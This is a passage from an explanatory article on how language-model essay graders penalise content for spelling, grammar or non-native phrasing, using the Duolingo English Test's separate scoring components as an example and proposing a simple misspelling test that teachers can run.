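The researchers made the same changes to answers in mathematics and programming, where scores hardly changed. Only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, a drop of 0.40 for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A model can check whether x = 4 regardless of how the student explains it. An argument is harder to separate from its wording, and a casual rewrite may make it less precise, so some of the penalty for informal essays could be fair. Jadhav and colleagues report one human mark per question, not one for each version,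 so we can't tell whether human raters with the same instructions would have given similar marks to each version.

Jadhav and colleagues' experiment shows that these instructions did not remove the penalty. It did not include a run without the instructions, so we can't tell whether they reduced it. This evidence is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that the models' association between style and quality is too deep for a prompt to change.

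Grammar errors should lower a student's mark for grammar, but lowering the content mark for them penalises the student for something the content criterion excludes. If the rubric also has a language criterion, the student loses marks twice for the same errors. Students who write English as a second language or have had little practice in formal writing are most at risk.

### The Duolingo English Test: one component for each judgement

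Some test providers limit this problem through the design of the scoring system instead of the prompt. The Duolingo English Test, which universities use to check applicants' English, marks writing on four criteria. Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) gives an example of an automatic measurement for each:

| Criterion | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|
| Content | How similar the answer is in meaning to the question |
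| Discourse coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model fine-tuned on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | The share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | How complex the sentence structures are |

The language model's rating counts only towards coherence. Huang and colleagues, whose main comparison is the Duolingo design, explain that such a rating can affect the score only through its own component, so the provider can measure its contribution. They quote a 2026 Duolingo report by Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai, which argues that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

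An invented example shows the benefit. Suppose the four criteria count equally on a scale from 0 to 6, and spelling errors lead the model to rate an answer's coherence two points too low. The overall mark falls by half a point. If the same model gave the overall mark directly, the student could lose the full two points, and nobody could trace the loss to coherence.

The design limits the damage from a bad rating, but the rating still doesn't measure coherence alone. The two points in the example are still wrong, and the spelling errors may count again under vocabulary. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.61 between the directions for cohesion and vocabulary, which is a reason to test for this, although Duolingo's fine-tuned model may behave differently from their base models.

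Duolingo reports that its automated writing scores correlate at 0.85 with human ratings, and that two human raters correlate at 0.87. It infers that the scorer uses the same qualities as the human raters and weights them equally. The figures don't support this, because a scorer can match overall ratings for other reasons, as the essay-length results on ASAP 2.0 showed. A better test would compare each component score with human marks for the corresponding criterion alone.

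Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) gives a similar figure, reporting agreement with humans "about 85% of the time". If this is the same 0.85, it is a mistake, because a correlation is not a percentage of matching marks. In the earlier example with six essays, Model A's marks have a correlation of 0.98 with the human marks but match them on only one essay.

A school can't easily copy Duolingo's system, which learned from thousands of human-marked answers, but it can repeat the experiment on degraded answers at almost no cost. A teacher could misspell ten words in an essay, change nothing else, and have the model mark both versions several times on each criterion. If the mark for evidence falls along with the mark for language, the model is not judging the two criteria separately.
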